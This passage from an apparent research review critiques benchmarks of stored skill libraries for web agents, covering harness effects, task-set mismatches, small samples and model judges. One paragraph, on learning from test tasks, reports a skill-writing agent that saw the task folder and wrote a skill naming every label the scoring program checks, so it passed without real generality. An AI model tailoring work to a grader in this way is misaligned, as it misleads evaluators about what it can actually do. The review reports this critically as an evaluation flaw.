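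A selector that finds the wrong element is worse than one that finds nothing. *Web Element Relocalization in Evolving Web Applications* (2025) gives the example of a selector for the second item in a menu, which was originally a button for calling a phone number. After a redesign, the selector finds the "Support" button. The script continues and fails later, so the developer has to work backwards to find the mistake. A wish-list skill with this fault could press "Add to Cart" instead without causing an error.

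These tools could help maintain libraries like SkillWeaver's, whose functions contain selectors. They can't repair a routine that now needs an extra step. They also can't detect when an agent has chosen the wrong skill, a problem that test scripts don't have because they always run the same steps.

### Matching the remedy to the change

The remedies suit different changes:

| Remedy | Altered buttons and fields | New order of steps | Unexpected pop-up |
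|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing selectors | Can help if the old element is still recognisable | Can't help | Can't help |
| Checking assumptions in advance | Can find changed addresses, but may miss moved buttons | May miss it | Can't predict it |
| SKILL.nb | The model takes over the affected step | The model can replan the remaining steps | Depends on the model closing it |
| Reranking actions | Gains of 3 to 4 points | Almost no gain | Gains of 2 to 7 points |
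| Learning a new library | No gain in one small test | Should help, but lacks a direct test | No gain in one small test |

SKILL.nb handles the widest range of website changes because it lets the model solve whatever the code can't. This helps less with pop-ups, since AWM's model was also free to close them but usually failed the task.

A stored script can't predict when a pop-up will appear, but it can include a general rule for closing one, as ContractSkill does with its recovery rules. Chen and colleagues' claim that no repair to a stored script can anticipate a pop-up therefore seems too strong. Even a one-sentence instruction in the agent's prompt to close any window that covers the page might recover many of the lost tasks. This would be a simple baseline to compare with reranking, but the SkillShift-Bench experiments don't include it.

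## Do stored skills cause the measured gains?

An agent with a skill library usually differs from its baseline in other ways too. It may have a different prompt, a clearer view of the page, more steps or extra model calls. Any of these can raise the success rate, so a gain is good evidence for the skills only if the agent used them and the rest of the system stayed the same.

### Most tasks in SkillShift-Bench involved no skill call

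SkillShift-Bench, which tests agents on changed websites, also counts how often they call a skill. Chen and colleagues report these averages over three models and six versions of the sites:

| Method | Skill calls per task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| ASI | 0.16 | 36.3% |
| WALT | 0.09 | 34.8% |
| SkillWeaver | 1.35 | 20.2% |

ASI's agent averaged 0.16 skill calls per task, so it used only ordinary actions in at least 84% of tasks. WALT did best on WordPress, where it completed 55.4% of the tasks and averaged 0.00 skill calls per task.

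A function can help a little without being called. For example, an agent that sees `open_marketing_reviews` in its list of actions can infer which menu contains the reviews. Measuring that effect would require a run without skills, which neither the main results nor the supplementary experiments include.

SkillWeaver called the most skills and scored lowest, but its low score may come mainly from the agent around the skill library, because Chen and colleagues ran each method in its original software. With Claude Haiku 4.5, SkillWeaver's agent made practically no skill calls and completed only 18.3% of the tasks. With GPT-5 mini, it made 2.16 calls per task and completed 25.0%. Only about 2% of its calls failed.

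Another of their experiments shows that skill calls and success can be only loosely connected. On Magento, they varied how many possible actions the reranking method considered at each step. Going from two to four cut skill calls from 0.24 per task to 0.02, while success fell only from 39.2% to 37.7%. That small drop combines a six-point fall on pages without pop-ups and a rise of more than seven points on pages with them. The fall may mean that the skills were useful on pages without pop-ups, but considering more actions could also have distracted the agent there.

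### The same library in a different harness

Wang, Wu and colleagues, who built WebXSkill, ran SkillWeaver and WALT in their original harnesses and then moved both libraries into WebXSkill's harness. These are the success rates on WebArena:

| Library | GPT-5, original harness | GPT-5, WebXSkill's harness | Qwen3.5-122B, original harness | Qwen3.5-122B, WebXSkill's harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
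| None | – | 59.7% | – | 45.5% |
| SkillWeaver | 37.4% | 59.7% | 43.8% | 43.5% |
| WALT | 42.9% | 62.3% | 44.2% | 44.2% |

With GPT-5, changing the harness raised SkillWeaver's score by 22 points and WALT's by 19. In the same harness, WebXSkill scores about ten points higher than SkillWeaver, so the 32-point gap between WebXSkill's 69.5% and SkillWeaver's 37.4% overstates the advantage of its skills.

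The size of the harness effect is doubtful, however, because Wang, Wu and colleagues were testing competitors and probably knew how to get the best out of their own software. They did give the rival libraries a fairer chance by moving them into that software.

The Qwen results are also hard to reconcile with a large harness effect. Without skills, Qwen scored 14 points below GPT-5, but it scored higher than GPT-5 in both original harnesses. Changing the harness made almost no difference to Qwen's scores. WALT's scores with Qwen are identical in the two harnesses on all five sites, which may be a copying error. Perhaps the older harnesses didn't work well with GPT-5.

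The GPT-5 scores also seem to come from different sets of tasks. SkillWeaver's 37.4% in its original harness is the plain average of five site scores, all of which match whole numbers of tasks in WebArena's full set of 764 single-site tasks. Four of the five are impossible in the cleaned set of 154 tasks that the researchers used for the other scores. WALT's site scores don't fit the cleaned set either. If the full set is harder, part of the apparent harness effect comes from the difference in tasks.

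The comparison inside WebXSkill's harness avoids this problem. There, SkillWeaver's functions added nothing to GPT-5's success rate, although they added seven points to GPT-4o's in SkillWeaver's own tests. The better model or the better harness could have made the functions unnecessary, and these experiments can't separate the two effects.

### What WebXSkill's failures had in common

Wang, Wu and colleagues also inspected all 47 tasks that WebXSkill's agent failed when software ran the skills. The agent had called no skill in 17 of them (36%). In another 18 (38%), the skills had worked but the agent went wrong afterwards. Faulty skills can therefore account for at most about a quarter of the failures.

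The most common mistake was to finish the procedure correctly and then report the wrong answer, which more reliable clicking wouldn't fix. For instance, a skill might open the right list of orders, but the model might then misread the total.

The agent succeeded in 79 of the 109 tasks where it called a skill (72%) and in 28 of the other 45 (62%). The skills may not have caused this difference, because the agent chose when to call them, and tasks that match a stored routine may be more ordinary and so easier.

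### Human experts and models as skill writers

The strongest evidence that skills can cause gains comes from outside the web. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 87 command-line tasks in fields such as science, finance and software engineering. Each agent attempts the same task with and without curated skills, in the same harness. A program checks the result, and the instructions don't tell the agent which skill to use. The researchers rejected skills that contained the solution to a particular task.

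The 16.2-point average gain that Lu and colleagues cite comes from the first version of *SkillsBench*, published in February 2026, which tested seven combinations of model and harness. The current version tests 18, and curated skills raise the average from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 points. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points.

The two averages are similar, but they come from different tests. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) compares the current tasks with an earlier set of 86 and finds only 79 in common, some with changed instructions or skills.

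The result for self-written skills has gone from no average benefit to a clear loss:

| Harness and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

One agent produces the self-written skills by reading the task and writing instructions without solving it. A fresh agent then attempts the task with those instructions available. Li, Liu and colleagues found that in 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs they examined, the agent never mentioned the new skills. They also found that in Claude Code, writing the skill sometimes used up the time for the task.

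Some skills also presented errors as fact. One listed millimetres as the unit of a 3D scan, which made the calculated mass wrong by a factor of a thousand. The researchers later changed the scoring program to also accept answers based on millimetres, so this example isn't clear-cut.

An 11-point drop accompanied skills that the agent never opened, which is odd because an unread file can't mislead the agent. Missing runs explain at most one point of the drop for Codex and three for Gemini CLI. The researchers chose runs with extreme results, so the skills may have done more harm in other runs. The setup may also have differed in some way unrelated to the skills' contents.

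This test provides little evidence about ASI, SkillWeaver or WALT, because those systems write a skill after an agent has carried out the routine, and then test it. The self-written skills in SkillsBench are closer to ContractSkill's unrepaired drafts, which also did worse than no skill on VisualWebArena. A model also wrote WebXSkill's whole library, from recorded runs, and GPT-5 did better with that library than without it.

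The measured gain from curated skills is probably larger than most users should expect. The benchmark excludes tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and uses only skills from the top quarter for quality. Its skills average 10.1 on its 12-point quality scale, compared with 6.2 for skills in general. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) adds that nearly all the evidence comes from tests with a hand-picked skill and an agent that remembers no earlier work. It proposes comparing no skill, a hand-picked skill and automatic selection from a library, with and without memory, but has no results yet.

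Even with this selection, skills lowered the success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. Some skills prescribed an unnecessarily complicated method, and others led the agent away from a simpler approach that would have worked.

The skills that helped most supplied knowledge the models lacked. In a task that involved identifying rivers at risk of flooding, agents succeeded 1.9% of the time without a skill and 68.5% with one that named the statistical distribution American government hydrologists use and the functions to call. A wish-list routine adds no such knowledge, because the agent can usually find the button by looking at the page. In SkillsBench, skills helped less in software engineering (11.6 points), which models already know well, than in natural science (28.8 points). Li, Liu and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to agents that operate graphical interfaces.

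### Learning from the test tasks

AWM and ASI learn from the same tasks they are scored on. Wang, Wu and colleagues, whose own system practises on made-up tasks, say this risks leaking test information into the skill library.

Neither AWM nor ASI has access to the correct answers, and both make new skills available only for later tasks, so "leakage" is a rather strong word for what they do. An office worker learns a new system in much the same way, though WebArena's repeated templates make the learning easier than usual.

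Wang, Wu and colleagues tested how much familiarity with the test helps by building a second library from runs on the test tasks themselves:

| Skills learned from | Success | Tasks with a skill call | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up practice tasks | 69.5% | 70.8% | 9.3 |
| The test tasks | 68.2% | 86.4% | 8.1 |

The agent used the second library more often and finished in fewer steps, but it completed two fewer tasks. Success rose from 70.0% to 86.7% on the code-hosting site and fell from 57.7% to 46.2% on the map site. These sites had only 30 and 26 tasks, so the changes may mean little. Seeing the test tasks in advance seems to have made the skills fit better without raising overall success.

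SkillsBench contains a clearer case of leakage. For a task about fixing a web page that jumps around as it loads, the agent writing the skill had access to the folder where the task would later run. The skill it wrote listed the exact components at fault and every label the scoring program would check, so it would be useless for any other page. The agent given this skill passed every time, while agents given the curated skill never did.

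An agent whose skill library grows during a test should be compared with one that has the same chance to learn but stores its experience differently, such as in plain notes. Otherwise the score combines the benefit of experience with the benefit of storing it as a skill.

### Small samples and model judges

Many of the reported gains are small compared with the variation between runs. In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues ran every agent three times. With GPT-5.4-mini, the standard deviation for an agent without skills reached 4.8 points on WebArena's 106 forum tasks, so a five-point gain in one run could easily disappear in the next. The result of the ASI experiment that separated the effect of calling a skill from that of reading it depended on two tasks on a single site.

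Even WebXSkill's ten-point gain on WebArena, 15 tasks out of 154, could be due to chance. If skills made no difference and the two sets of runs were independent, a gap at least that large would occur about 7% of the time. Both agents attempted the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison could give a firmer answer, but WebXSkill doesn't report one.

Their 14-point gain on WebVoyager was measured on about three times as many tasks and is far too large to be chance, but a model decided which runs succeeded. On Online-Mind2Web, Wang, Wu and colleagues used three different judges. Compared with an agent that could take three ordinary actions at once, running skills added 8.3 points according to GPT-4.1, 9.7 according to GPT-5.1 and 3.3 according to WebJudge, a model trained to judge such runs. Skills scored higher under all three judges, but the smallest gain is only ten tasks out of 300.

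A lenient judge could create a false gain only if it is more lenient towards the agent with skills. For example, an agent that calls skills leaves a shorter, tidier record, which the judge might be more likely to mark as a success. Having people score a sample of runs would show whether this happens.

### Do better models still gain?

Hajimiri and colleagues tested whether newer models would do better to spend the same tokens on extra steps. They gave AWM, ASI and ReasoningBank ten steps per task, and an agent without skills 15. They used 655 WebArena tasks, leaving out the map site. The table shows success rates, with thousands of tokens per task in brackets:

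| Model | No skills, 15 steps | AWM | ASI | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.8% (74) | 39.3% (99) | 41.0% (107) | 39.3% (83) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.7% (90) | 27.0% (89) | 29.0% (100) | 24.6% (81) |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 42.1% (96) | 38.0% (115) | 40.2% (126) | 37.0% (102) |

The agent without skills scored highest with all three models. With Gemini, ASI used 46% more tokens and completed fewer tasks. The token count includes the calls that write and check skills, which many earlier papers left out.

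This is a serious challenge to systems that learn during use, but it doesn't show that their skills are useless. The agent without skills also had software that removed repeated text from each page. The other three could have used it too, and might have done better. The main table has no agent without skills at ten steps, so we can't see what the skills added at that limit. On the forum with Gemini, the agent without skills needed 15 steps to match AWM's score at ten. The workflows seem to have saved steps there, although those steps would have cost less than the workflows did.

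The results were closer in a test on business software. With Qwen, ReasoningBank and the agent without skills both completed 55.6% of the tasks, while AWM completed 53.5% and ASI 48.5%.

Libraries built in advance are different because the agent doesn't spend compute on learning during each task. In the WebXSkill experiment, agents with and without skills could both take up to 30 steps. GPT-5 averaged only 10.4 steps without skills, so it rarely ran short, and a higher limit probably wouldn't have closed the ten-point gap. The total compute per task would still depend on how many tasks use the library, because building it takes compute too.

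Researchers often suggest that weaker models gain more from skills. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) finds this pattern within the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. But much of the gain it measures comes from agents following the skill's instructions more closely, and the agents without the skill never saw those instructions. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, finds larger relative gains for weaker models in several papers but treats the pattern as a hypothesis because the papers use different harnesses and definitions of gain.

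SkillsBench shows no simple trend. These four models all used the same harness, called OpenHands:

| Model | No skills | Curated skills | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.7% | 54.1% | 8.4 |
| GLM 5.1 | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.1 |

The weakest model gained the least, but the strongest still gained almost 16 points. To benefit, a model has to be good enough to follow a skill, and the skill has to contain something the model couldn't easily work out for itself.

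Weak models may also have more trouble writing skills than using them. Hajimiri and colleagues found that the three learning methods fell furthest behind with GPT-5.4-mini, the weakest of their models, and suggest that it stored misleading lessons and then couldn't ignore them. Since GPT-4o-mini benefited from GPT-4o's functions, a weak model would probably do better with a stronger model's library than with skills it writes itself.

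For strong models, the case for stored web routines increasingly depends on cost and speed. GPT-5 took about one step fewer per task when software ran WebXSkill's skills, a modest saving that grows on repetitive work. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are stronger than any model in these web experiments, but their gains in SkillsBench came from expert knowledge used at a command line. Those gains are weak evidence about whether such models still need help finding page controls, such as a wish-list button.
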